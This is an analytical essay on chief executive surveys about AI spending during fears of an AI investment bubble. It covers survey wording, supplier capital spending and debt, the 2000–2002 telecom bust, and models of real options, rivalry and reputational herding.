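The share of companies making a large commitment to AI appeared to halve between the 2025 and March surveys, but there is a good chance that it did not fall at all. Sampling error cannot explain the gap, since the 95% intervals run from about 77% to 85% for 2025 and from 32% to 51% for March, but changes to the question could. The 2025 question was about "budget" and the March question was about "capital budget". The bands also changed, so a company at exactly 10% was in the 10–20% band in 2025 but in the 5–10% band in March. If a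 large part of the 37% in March's 5–10% band were at exactly 10%, much of the gap would disappear.

It is unclear what the 2025 respondents meant by "budget". They almost certainly did not mean everything their companies spend. For a company with yearly costs of $1 billion, 10–20% would be $100 million to $200 million, while the average BCG found for 2025 was 0.8% of revenue. Many were more likely thinking of a technology budget or money for new projects. The March responses are open to the same doubt, even though "capital budget" is a more precise term.

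KPMG's question on priorities comes closer to showing a trend. In 2025, 74% of the American chief executives called AI a top investment priority, and Marketplace reported that nearly four in five did in the October 2026 survey. Both samples had 400 people, so a rise of about five points could be due to chance. A company can also make AI a priority without spending more on it, for example by protecting its AI budget while cutting everything else.

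Teneo, a firm that advises chief executives, asked directly about changes in AI spending. In the survey it published in December 2025, *CEO and Investor Confidence Remains Strong Heading Into 2026 Despite Global Headwinds*, 68% of chief executives planned to increase their AI spending in 2026. Teneo questioned more than 350 chief executives of listed companies worldwide between 14 October and 10 November. All the companies had revenue of at least $1 billion, twice KPMG's minimum.

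Teneo's question would have detected the company's cut in AI from 15% to 6%, which KPMG's could not. But it doesn't measure how much a company spends. A company that raised its AI spending from $10,000 to $20,000 would count among the 68%, while one that held steady at $500 million would not.

TechRadar's *CEOs seem determined to keep spending on AI* pointed out that the 68% was only two points higher than a year earlier, and took this as a sign of consistent spending plans "rather than a huge spike". With about 350 respondents, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the share of companies raising their spending had probably not changed much. Spending itself could still have been growing fast. If two thirds of companies of equal size raise their AI spending by 20% and the rest hold steady, the total grows by about 13%, even if the share of companies making increases is the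 same as the year before.

Teneo's results, like KPMG's, reached the public as a contrast. Mousicos (2025), in *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns*, contrasted the 68% with the finding that fewer than half of AI projects had earned back their cost, and wrote that "very few" had produced meaningful returns. The underlying numbers in Teneo's *Scaling AI for Success* are less bleak. Chief executives estimated that 44% of projects for internal efficiency had a tangible return, compared with 40% for administration and 39% for work with customers, though nobody audited the projects.

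Teneo also asked how soon new AI projects would pay off. Only 16% of chief executives at companies with revenue of $10 billion or more expected a positive return within six months, compared with 52% at the smaller companies and 53% of the 400 professional investors in the survey. This helps explain the planned increases, because the heads of the largest companies often did not expect a project to have paid for itself yet.

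By May 2026, EY's *Geopolitics tops the CEO Agenda as leaders tighten focus on profitability* (2026) had reported that 80% of chief executives were increasing their AI spending. The match with KPMG's 80% is a coincidence, since EY counted companies that were spending more and KPMG counted companies above a threshold. EY's result and Teneo's are better evidence than the March survey that most large companies planned to keep investing, but neither is limited to chief executives who believed in a bubble.

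## How a fall in AI valuations would reach the companies that buy AI

KPMG did not say what its respondents took "an AI investment bubble" to mean. The phrase could refer to overpriced shares, overbuilding or wasted purchases, and only the last would mean that a chief executive's own company was making a mistake.

### Three meanings of an AI bubble

Overpriced shares hurt the people who own them, but the company's products may still be good. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its customers that year got equipment that worked, but its shares did not regain their peak until December 2025, even though its yearly revenue had roughly tripled.

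Overbuilding means suppliers build more data centres than customers will pay to use. The owners and their lenders bear most of the resulting loss. Overbuilding can happen even when share prices are reasonable, because suppliers have to guess demand years ahead.

Wasted purchases hurt the buyers, who pay for AI tools that do not help them. Suppose an insurer pays $3 million a year for a system that sorts claims and saves $4 million of staff time, a return of 33%. If the chip maker Nvidia's shares halve, the system will still sort as many claims as before. The insurer's chief executive can therefore have a good reason to renew the contract even while believing that AI shares are overpriced and that there are too many data centres.

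The belief that companies are wasting money on AI is harder to hold on its own, because suppliers' revenue ultimately comes from buyers. If most buyers are wasting their money and eventually stop buying, AI shares are overpriced and many of the data centres are surplus. A chief executive who thinks AI pays off at their own company but not at others is assuming that their company is an exception.

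The tool's price also links the three meanings. If the claims system costs the supplier $5 million a year to provide, the supplier's investors are covering $2 million of that for the insurer. The insurer's 33% return then depends on those investors staying optimistic.

### Where a buyer's money goes

The insurer might pay a model developer such as Anthropic directly, or a cloud company that resells the developer's model. Either way, much of the money goes on computing, because processing each claim uses chip time and electricity. Developers rent most of their computing from cloud companies, which use the rent to pay for data centres and the equipment in them. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the other 35% on data centres, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Much of the server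 money ends up with chip makers such as Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD.

A cloud company pays for a server when it buys it, but earns the rent over the server's working life, which Alphabet generally estimates at six years. The insurer may be free to cancel after one year. Cloud companies used to cover the upfront cost from the profits of their older businesses, and they now also sell large amounts of bonds, which are loans that investors can trade.

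Some of the borrowing is indirect. A cloud company can help set up a separate company that borrows to build a data centre, and promise to lease the building once it is ready. The separate company owes the loan, but the lender is relying on the cloud company's promise. Fitzgerald reports that Meta has a 20% share of projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and has committed to leasing the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

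Suppliers also invest in each other. Amazon and Alphabet both own part of Anthropic and rent computing to it. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) notes that both have billions of dollars at stake in the company. Nvidia has a network of investments and financial guarantees worth billions, according to *纳指100逼近熊市，8.5万亿美元灰飞烟灭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage.

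Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends all of it on the chip maker's chips. The chip maker can record $10 billion of sales although no insurer, bank or hospital has paid for anything. The transaction is real, since the developer has chips and the chip maker has shares in the developer. But the sales reflect what investors hope buyers will pay later, and if the developer fails, the chip maker loses both a customer and an investment.

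### What suppliers are spending and earning

The largest cloud companies have raised their spending plans since the March survey.

| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
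| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The October forecasts add up to $720–740 billion, up from about $650 billion when KPMG was collecting its answers. Amazon's figure includes warehouses, so not all of the total is for AI. In the third quarter the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

This is using up their cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell to $62 billion over the 12 months to September from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, though Alphabet's shortfall of $9.1 billion was partly due to a European fine and a bill for stock.

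The Bank of England estimated that the big cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is over twice the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank put the cloud companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

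The usual measure of model developers' revenue is annualised revenue, which extends a recent period's sales to a full year. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion in early October, about $20 billion less than earlier reports suggested (Mills, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Axios, 2026). It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's target for the quarter (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries*, 2026).

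Anthropic has also committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is well over $100 billion a year for about four years. Its revenue would have to average about a third more than the October pace to pay for the computing alone.

Share prices have swung widely. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies that leans heavily towards technology, set a record in early October. At its low on 25 November, it was down 20% from that record, a loss of more than $8.5 trillion in market value, and six chip companies accounted for over 60% of the fall. The index recovered most of that day's loss by the close. It finished November at 27,065, nearly 14% below its peak of 31,361, based on the levels in EconoTimes' *Nasdaq-100 Ends November Down More Than 4%, About 13% Below October Peak* (2026). Anthropic's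 newly listed shares fell below their offer price of $83 in the same week.

The news about OpenAI's revenue set off another fall on 4 December. The broader Nasdaq Composite lost 2.4%, Nvidia lost 7.8%, and the cloud company Oracle reached its lowest price in more than three years. Nvidia had other troubles that week, including a late financial filing and a Senate hearing about chips that had ended up in China, so worries about AI spending were not the only cause of the fall. It was also far smaller than the crash of 2000. Going by the year-to-date figures in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026), the Nasdaq Composite was still up about 4% for the year after the December fall.

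### The case for a bubble and the case against

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November described most of what would make an AI bubble dangerous, though it avoided declaring that there was one. It said AI investment had supported global growth and that its financing had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank thought this had made trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to another. It was particularly concerned that investors might lower their expectations of future AI revenue, because suppliers have made commitments on the assumption that the revenue will come. OpenAI's missed target, eight days later, was a small example of this danger.

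In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, claimed that the big technology companies were overstating their profits by assuming in their accounts that chips last longer than they do. He estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

A rough calculation shows why the lifespan matters so much. Take $730 billion, the middle of the 2026 forecasts, and suppose all four companies divide it as Alphabet does, with servers lasting six years and buildings 20 years:

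yearly cost = (0.65 × 730) / 6 + (0.35 × 730) / 20 ≈ $92 billion

That figure covers wear and ageing from one year's investment and excludes electricity, staff and interest. It rises to about $171 billion if servers are worth renting for only three years. Spending $1 trillion in 2027 would add $126 billion a year, even if servers are worth renting for six years. Anthropic and OpenAI together have annualised revenue of $131 billion, and they have many other expenses.

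Cloud companies have other AI customers, and they use AI in their own advertising and search businesses. But the finances work only if revenue keeps growing quickly, and the best evidence against a bubble is that it has. You and Bye (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, calculated in *An update on AI’s most important number* that the two developers' combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. They noted that technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. By contrast, most of the dot-com companies that failed had little revenue.

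There are also signs that the data centres are in use. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong cloud growth at both companies in October. When Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries of capacity from other firms, which suggests that its existing data centres were not sitting empty. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, though it has an incentive to sound optimistic in public.

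You and Bye wrote in August, before OpenAI's revenue levelled off. Anthropic's revenue has kept growing, from a reported $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion three months later. At that rate it would grow about 2.4-fold in a year, which is still very fast but much slower than in early 2026, when it tripled in a quarter. Ehsan points out that Anthropic warns of slower growth in its own filing.

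The revenue figures are good evidence against overbuilding so far. They are weaker evidence against overpriced shares, since a company can double its sales and still disappoint investors who bought shares expecting sales to triple. They also don't rule out wasted purchases, because they don't measure what buyers gain from their spending. If the two developers' combined revenue doubles each year, it will pass $500 billion by late 2028 and the spending may look sensible. If it stalls for a year or two, as OpenAI's has for two months, the servers will age before enough customers arrive to pay for them.

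### How a crash would reach a buyer

A buyer could lose its supplier. The insurer would then have to move its claims system to another developer's model, test it again on old claims and negotiate a new contract, which might take months. A large developer would probably find a rescuer or keep operating through bankruptcy, because its customers are among its most valuable assets. A small firm selling a claims tool built on another company's model could shut down much faster.

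Price rises are a more likely problem. Meta told investors in October that its Muse models were very expensive to run and would become profitable after efficiency improved greatly and revenue grew. Meta can wait for that because it has an advertising business. A supplier that depends on investors would have to charge closer to the full cost as soon as they stopped funding it. A price increase from $3 million to $4 million would wipe out the insurer's gain. Competition limits how far prices can rise. The Bank of England noted that open-weight models, which anyone can download, could be cheaper to run than proprietary ones.

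Overbuilding would instead push prices down. For example, if a server costs $30,000, lasts six years and needs $2,000 of electricity and upkeep a year, its owner needs about $7,000 a year in rent to justify buying it. Once the server is in place, though, any rent above $2,000 a year is better than switching it off. If there are too many servers, owners will undercut each other, and someone who buys the same machine nearly new from a bankrupt company for $6,000 can break even at $3,000 a year.

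So a crash could make AI more expensive by ending investors' subsidies, or cheaper by leaving a glut of servers, depending on which effect is larger. The result may differ between suppliers, because a developer with years of expensive leases ahead of it cannot easily cut its prices when server rents fall, while a newcomer can rent at the new price. Buyers who had signed long contracts with the older developer would be the last to benefit.

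A fall in AI valuations could also raise borrowing costs for companies, whether or not they use AI. The Bank of England warned that investors with heavy losses on shares might have to sell other assets, including government bonds, which would raise borrowing costs well outside the technology industry. If the company with $1 billion of revenue in the earlier example had $250 million of debt to renew, a rise of one percentage point in its interest rate would cost it $2.5 million a year, the same amount it put into AI from its capital budget.

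The effect on interest rates is uncertain, however. The Bank also thinks that AI companies' demand for money may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so a sudden end to their borrowing would ease that pressure. Lenders might charge less in general but more to companies that looked risky. The Bank found little effect on other markets when AI shares fell this autumn.

A crash could also reduce AI buyers' sales by making households spend less. A year earlier, the Bank had warned that a sharp fall in share prices could reduce British households' wealth, The Edge Singapore reported. Economists mostly estimate that people cut their yearly spending by two to five cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If American households had borne the whole $8.5 trillion loss of late November and it had lasted, a cut of three cents on the dollar would have lowered their spending by about $255 billion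 a year, a little over 1% of US consumer spending. The real effect would be smaller, because foreigners and institutions own many of the shares and prices partly recovered.

Some AI buyers would lose customers more directly. The $720–740 billion in the cloud companies' forecasts is income for builders, makers of electrical equipment, engineering firms and their banks, many of which use AI in their own work. A cut in data centre construction could cost them far more than any change in the price of their AI tools.

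Lost sales are probably the largest risk for most buyers. BCG found that the average company planned to spend about 1.7% of its revenue on AI, which is $17 million for a company with $1 billion of revenue. If AI prices doubled, that company would pay another $17 million. A 5% fall in sales would reduce its profit by about the same amount, assuming it lost 35 cents of profit on each dollar of lost sales. A chief executive who correctly expects the company's AI tools to survive a crash could therefore still underestimate the harm to the company.

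Investors did not seem very worried in early December that a fall in AI valuations would hurt the companies that buy AI. An hour before trading closed on the 4th, the S&P 500 index of large American companies was down 1.5%, but more of its members had risen than fallen, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). The beauty retailer Ulta and the grocer Kroger both rose after good results. The losses were mostly among AI suppliers, but one day is limited evidence, and a weak jobs report was also moving share prices.

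### The telecommunications bust of 2000–2002

The closest precedent is the building of fibre-optic networks, which carry internet traffic through glass cables. After a 1996 law opened American telephone markets to more competition, telecommunications companies invested about $500 billion in five years, mostly with borrowed money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent slightly more than that in the first nine months of 2026, though these figures are not adjusted for inflation and consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000.

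The builders relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the claimed rate, but eightfold at the rate they found. Equipment makers made things worse by lending to their own customers. Lucent, one of the largest, had committed about $8 billion to such loans by 2000, and had to write off much of the money when the customers failed.

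In 2002 the research firm TeleGeography estimated that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use. That figure overstates the waste, because most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench, so it made sense to lay spare strands at the same time. Even so, there was far too much capacity, and the price of sending data long distances fell by about 90% within a few years. The network operator Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July with $107 billion of assets, the largest American bankruptcy until then, after admitting to a huge accounting fraud.

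Customers mostly came out of the telecom crash well. WorldCom kept its network running throughout its bankruptcy. Customers of smaller companies suffered most. NorthPoint, for example, which sold fast internet connections, shut down in March 2001 and cut off about 100,000 lines at very short notice. Buyers who survived the 2001 recession then had years of cheap bandwidth, which video services such as YouTube later depended on.

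The comparison fails in several ways. One is that fibre lasts for decades, so the surplus fibre of 2002 was still useful in 2010. Surplus AI servers would be useful for perhaps six years, or less if newer chips made them uneconomic to run, though the buildings and power connections would last longer. Buyers would therefore have less time to benefit from low prices.

Most of the fibre was also unused when prices collapsed, whereas cloud companies are still waiting for capacity to arrive. Many of the fibre builders were young companies with little money beyond what they could borrow, while Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta have large, profitable businesses to fall back on. Smaller cloud companies that depend on debt look more like the telecommunications firms of 2000. One of them is CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out. Its shares were down 12% on 4 December.

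Another difference is that companies in 2003 already had a use for cheaper bandwidth. They were sending data and could send more for the same money. Cheaper AI helps only companies that have found a use for it, and in early 2026 many chief executives had yet to see a financial benefit from the AI they already had.

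## Why a company might spend on AI during a bubble

KPMG did not publish the chief executives' reasons for spending on AI. The simplest possibility is that those who believed in a bubble still expected AI to be profitable for their own companies, which is consistent with thinking that AI shares are overpriced. Other explanations apply even to a chief executive who doubts that the company will recover the money. Some of these would give the company's owners a good reason to approve the spending, while others only explain why it happens.

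### KPMG's explanation

Walsh's explanation, that chief executives see AI as "a required investment", clearly fits some spending on security. In the March survey, KPMG found that 91% of chief executives were concerned about malware attacks that use AI and 89% about AI-assisted phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. Criminals will keep using AI even if Nvidia's share price crashes, so companies will need defences just as much. But KPMG did not report how much of the AI money went on security, and it did not list security among the main aims.

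For other spending, Walsh's phrase leaves open what would happen to a company that refused. He mentioned "heated competition from traditional players and AI natives" (companies built around AI from the start), so he probably meant that it would lose customers. But executives might also feel required to spend on AI because the board expects it, which is a weaker reason from the owners' point of view. The phrase also doesn't specify an amount. A company could meet the requirement by buying a few hundred chatbot subscriptions or by rebuilding its whole claims department, and only the rebuilding would be much of a risk.

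If AI really is required, companies should keep paying for it even when the results disappoint. BCG asked about this two months before KPMG published its survey.

### The Boston Consulting Group survey

BCG, which also sells advice on AI, surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives. It asked what their organisations would do if their AI investments did not produce the desired financial impact within 12 months. BCG's slides show that 6% would pull back, 70% would "stay the course/make strategic changes" and 24% would add resources or bring in outside experts. BCG combined the last two groups and reported that 94% would continue.

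BCG's press release attributed the 94% to "chief executives", but the slide that shows the question gives the base as all 2,360 respondents, only 27% of whom were chief executives. The mistake makes a limited difference, because even if everyone who would pull back were a chief executive, about 78% of chief executives would still continue.

The answer that 70% chose is a bigger problem because it combines staying the course with making strategic changes, which are close to opposites. A company that planned to cancel half its AI projects could have chosen it. The press release describes the 94% as continuing "at current or higher levels", which goes further than that answer does. The question was also hypothetical, and most chief executives did not expect the disappointment it described. About 90% thought AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, would bring their companies a measurable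 return in 2026.

The spending plans varied widely between industries. Insurers and energy and utility companies planned to raise AI spending from 0.6% of revenue to 1.9%. Industrial and real estate companies planned to raise it only from 0.7% to 0.8%, which suggests that many of them felt no need to hurry.

BCG also asked the chief executives which of several statements best described how they felt about investing in AI.

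| Where the chief executives were | Confident that AI will pay off | Pressured to act or risk falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

In every region, more chief executives chose confidence than pressure, and in the United States the ratio was more than two to one. Wilkins was right that Western executives were more likely than others to report pressure, but these results are poor support for a headline saying that chief executives spend on AI "because all their friends are".

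The question understates pressure, because anyone who felt both confident and pressured had to pick one. The samples were also small, averaging 40 chief executives per market. At that size, the 95% interval would run from about 15% to 41% for the British figure and from 1% to 14% for the Indian one. So the gap between Britain and India is probably real, but the gap between the United States and the four European countries may not be. BCG suggested that Western chief executives face more scrutiny from investors. They may also be more willing to admit to pressure in a survey.

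### A trial as an option

A company can have good reason to spend money on something that will probably fail. A small investment now can give it a real option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. The economists Dixit and Pindyck used this idea in *The new option view of investment* to correct the older theory of when companies should invest.

Suppose a company can test an AI system for $10 million, with a 30% chance of success. If the test succeeds, the company can spend another $50 million on a full project worth $100 million. Otherwise the full project would be worth nothing.

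value of the trial = 0.3 × (100 − 50) − 10 = +$5 million

value of committing all $60 million at once = 0.3 × 100 − 60 = −$30 million

The trial loses money in 70% of cases but is still worth running. In those cases it saves the company from wasting $50 million on full commitment, which makes the trial $35 million better on average.

More uncertainty makes the trial more attractive. If the chance of success falls to 15% but success is worth $200 million, the average payoff is the same as before and full commitment still loses $30 million on average. But the trial is now worth 0.15 × 150 − 10 = $12.5 million, because the company can take the larger gain if the trial succeeds and loses only $10 million if it fails.

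Pessimism has the opposite effect. At the original 30% chance, the trial isn't worthwhile if the full project would be worth less than about $83 million. So the option argument can justify spending by a chief executive who is unsure what AI is worth, but not by one who is confident that AI will disappoint.

### Waiting for others to find out

The company could also let other companies run the trials. If their results show whether the system works, the company saves $10 million and can expect a gain of 0.3 × 50 = $15 million, three times the value of its own trial. The trial is better only if being late is costly. If L is the value lost by starting late on a project that works, the trial wins when:

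0.3 × (50 − L) < 5, so L > 33.3

Being late must therefore cost more than about $33 million, a third of the project's value. This could happen if the $100 million came in evenly over six years ending on a fixed date, and the company missed more than two of those years.

But other companies' results are an imperfect guide. A claims system may work for one insurer and fail at another with messier records. If other companies' results answered the question only half the time, and the company otherwise had to run its own trial, the threshold would fall to about $17 million. Falling prices favour waiting. If the full project cost $40 million by the time the company started, the saving would offset $10 million of the cost of being late.

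Much of the theory is about why companies should wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net value of $300, which looks like a good investment. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a net value of $386. Building now is better only if the factory costs less than $642, so its value of $1,100 must exceed its cost by about 70%.

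Pindyck's company learns the new price just by waiting. A company can learn the price of AI that way, but not whether its own staff can use it. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds this difference into a model with three choices: install an AI system fully, run a pilot, or wait. AI improves in the meantime whatever the company does, but the company learns to use it only through a pilot or a full installation. A pilot beats waiting if:

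cost of the pilot < δ × (expected value of the later choice with the pilot's lessons − expected value without them)

The discount factor δ is slightly below one because the benefit comes later. A pilot that produces an impressive demonstration but no lessons for the next AI model is worth almost nothing by this test.

Tewari also shows that rapid progress can be a reason to delay fully installing AI. The choice depends largely on how much of the later improvement the installed system can absorb without an expensive rebuild. In one example, a system that absorbs 20% of the improvement is worth −0.098 if installed now, compared with 0.117 for a pilot and 0.014 for waiting. If it absorbs 80%, installing it now is worth 0.358 and becomes the best choice. These values are in made-up units and illustrate the model; they are not estimates of real returns. Tewari works for a firm that invests in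 AI, though the model gives AI buyers as many reasons to hold back as to spend.

### Do companies treat AI as an option?

If companies thought this way, they would run trials, delay large commitments and drop projects that failed. There is some evidence of caution. In *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, Apotheker (2026) reports that 60% of the chief executives in BCG's survey had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worried about errors and malfunctions. BCG classed about 15% as "followers", who mostly limit themselves to pilots and small improvements and often wait for clearer evidence or for competitors to move. Tewari also cites research showing that, after ChatGPT's release, investment fell at companies whose staff did more of the work that generative AI can do.

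Investors seem to see options too. Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, found that shares of companies with workforces highly exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release, while lenders began to charge those companies more interest. The increase was nearly 0.08 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure. Gandhi and colleagues attribute both changes to a real option that ChatGPT gave these companies to reorganise their workforces. Shareholders gain most if a risky reorganisation succeeds, while lenders earn no extra interest from success and may lose money if it fails. The prices show how investors valued the option, but not how well managers would use it.

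BCG's 6% is evidence against the option explanation. A company that runs the $10 million trial and then builds the full project whatever the result has committed $60 million from the start, so its decision is worth −$30 million rather than +$5 million. One disappointing year may not be enough evidence to stop, and some of the 70% who chose to stay the course or make changes may have meant to end individual projects. But if few companies would ever pull back, most were not buying options.

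The option argument therefore justifies small, informative trials that a company is prepared to end. KPMG's budget figures don't show how much of the spending went to such trials. A company putting 20% of its capital budget into AI could be paying for 30 trials or one system it can't cancel.

### Keeping up with rivals

Investing late hurts a company most when rivals take its customers in the meantime. A company may then do best to invest in AI even if AI adds nothing to the industry's total profit. For example, in a market shared by two companies, investing might cost 4 and shift 6 in profit to the investor from a rival that does not invest.

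| | Rival invests | Rival does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Company invests** | Company −4, rival −4 | Company +2, rival −6 |
| **Company does not invest** | Company −6, rival +2 | Both 0 |

If the rival invests, the company loses 4 by investing and 6 by staying out. If the rival stays out, the company gains 2 by investing and nothing by staying out. Investing is better by 2 either way. The rival faces the same choice, so both invest and lose 4, although neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

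An agreement to hold back would not solve the problem, because each company would gain by breaking it, and competition law forbids many such agreements anyway. A chief executive could be certain that AI shares will crash and still have to invest, as long as AI shifts more profit from one company to the other than it costs. If it shifted only 3 in profit, neither company would have a reason to invest.

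The table also shows why returns on AI can be hard to interpret. Each company gains 6 for a cost of 4 compared with staying out, a return of 50%, but is 4 worse off than in the previous year. A chief executive who sees no financial benefit in the accounts, like most in PwC's survey, could therefore still be right to keep paying for AI. AI suppliers collect 8 in revenue from the two companies, so their sales can grow quickly even if AI brings their customers no joint benefit.

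In practice, the outcome is likely to be less bleak. If AI also saved each company 5 in costs, both would end at +1, and rivalry would only speed up an investment that made sense anyway. Customers may also gain if the companies compete by cutting prices or improving service.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a similar trap that works through wages. A company that replaces workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less, and other companies bear most of the lost sales. In this model, automation is each company's best choice whatever the others do, yet it leaves both workers and owners worse off. Individual companies' returns overstate the return to the whole economy.

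### Evidence of rivalry

Many chief executives fear falling behind, as we would expect if rivalry drives the spending. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, a survey of 2,500 chief executives, 65% feared that their business was missing opportunities because it invested too little. The figure was 53% a year earlier, according to UC Today's *CEOs Bullish on AI But Fear They're Falling Behind, Cisco Research Finds*. In an IBM survey covered in Tech.co's *Most AI Spending Is Driven by FOMO*, 64% of chief executives said the risk of falling behind had led them to invest in some technology before they knew how it would affect their business. PwC found that 42% of chief executives were most concerned about whether they were changing fast enough to keep up with technology.

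These figures are far above the 23% of American chief executives who told BCG that they felt pressured. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Cisco asked whether people had a worry, which many confident people do, while BCG asked them to pick the statement that fitted best. Cisco and IBM also sell equipment and software for AI, so they benefit when customers fear underinvesting. A company can also miss an opportunity, such as a cheaper way to handle invoices, without losing customers to a rival.

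BCG's industry figures can be used as a rough test of whether companies spend on AI mainly because they fear losing customers. If they do, spending should rise most where customers can easily switch. Insurance customers often can, and insurers planned to triple their AI spending. But energy and utility companies planned the same increase, and in many places only one company can supply people's electricity or water. Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation for this group, although it also includes energy companies with plenty of competition. A better test would be to ask chief executives whether they would cut AI spending if their main rivals did, but neither KPMG nor BCG reported asking this.

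Because the companies are rivals, the spending makes sense for each company's own shareholders, who would lose more if their company stayed out. The spending is much less attractive to an investor who owns both companies, such as an index fund, which would lose 8 if it owned all their shares.

### Safety in numbers

Chief executives also have their own careers to think about. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argued that managers who care about their reputations may herd, copying other managers' investments even when their own evidence suggests they shouldn't.

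Suppose half of all managers are able, but nobody knows which half, including the managers themselves. Before anyone sees any evidence, AI is equally likely to succeed or fail. Able managers all see the same evidence about AI, and it is right 80% of the time. The evidence other managers see is right only half the time.

One manager has invested, which suggests that the manager saw good evidence. A second manager has seen bad evidence and must now decide whether to invest. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the chance of success is still 50%. The table shows the probability outsiders would later assign to the second manager being able, if they assume that managers act on their own evidence.

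| Second manager's choice | If AI succeeds | If AI fails |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first manager and invest | 65% | 46% |
| Refuse to invest | 13% | 53% |

If both managers fail together, the second manager's reputation slips only from 50% to 46%. Being wrong alone cuts it to 13%. Being right alone raises it only to 53%, because two able managers would have seen the same evidence, so a disagreement suggests that at least one is not able. On average, the second manager's reputation is about 56% after copying and 33% after refusing. Outsiders may realize that the second manager would copy in any case. They would then learn nothing from the copying and keep their estimate at 50%, which is still better than 33%.

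Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, sums up the motive as "share the blame". Scharfstein and Stein thought this motive led to herding only if able managers tended to make the same mistakes, as they do in this example. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that this condition is necessary only in a special case. Managers can herd even when their evidence is independent, so herding may be more common than the original model implied.

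Ottaviani and Sørensen compare this with herding by people who don't care about their reputations. A company that sees several others buy AI may reasonably conclude that they have good evidence for it, and buy it too. Once enough have bought, the next company's own evidence is too weak to outweigh the crowd's example, so it copies them, and later companies learn nothing from its purchase. A thousand companies might then be relying on what the first few knew. Copying can be sensible for each company, but it makes the number of companies buying AI poor evidence that AI is worth buying.

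### Evidence of herding

Many chief executives see their jobs as depending on AI. Half of those in BCG's survey believed their job stability depended on getting AI right by 2026. Apotheker reports that more than half of the other executives thought the chief executive or the board should resign if the company lost market share because of a weak AI strategy. In a survey of 900 chief executives by the software company Dataiku, 78% said they could lose their job by the end of 2026 because of an AI failure, according to Tech Observer's *78% of Global CEOs Fear AI Failures Could Cost Them Their Jobs*.

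This is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. A chief executive who could lose the job over a failed AI project has a reason to avoid AI, unless failure is more forgivable when other companies fail too. Scharfstein and Stein's explanation depends on failure being more forgivable in that case, which neither BCG's question nor Dataiku's reported result covers. BCG's classification of about 70% of chief executives as "pragmatists", who "advance with the market rather than ahead of it", fits herding better. But companies that respond sensibly to the same news about AI would also move together.

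The later study *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compares award-winning stock analysts with runners-up of similar ability and links a high reputation to less herding. If chief executives behave the same way, those with long records of success should be more willing to hold back on AI spending than newly appointed ones. BCG's slides don't break down the answers by experience.

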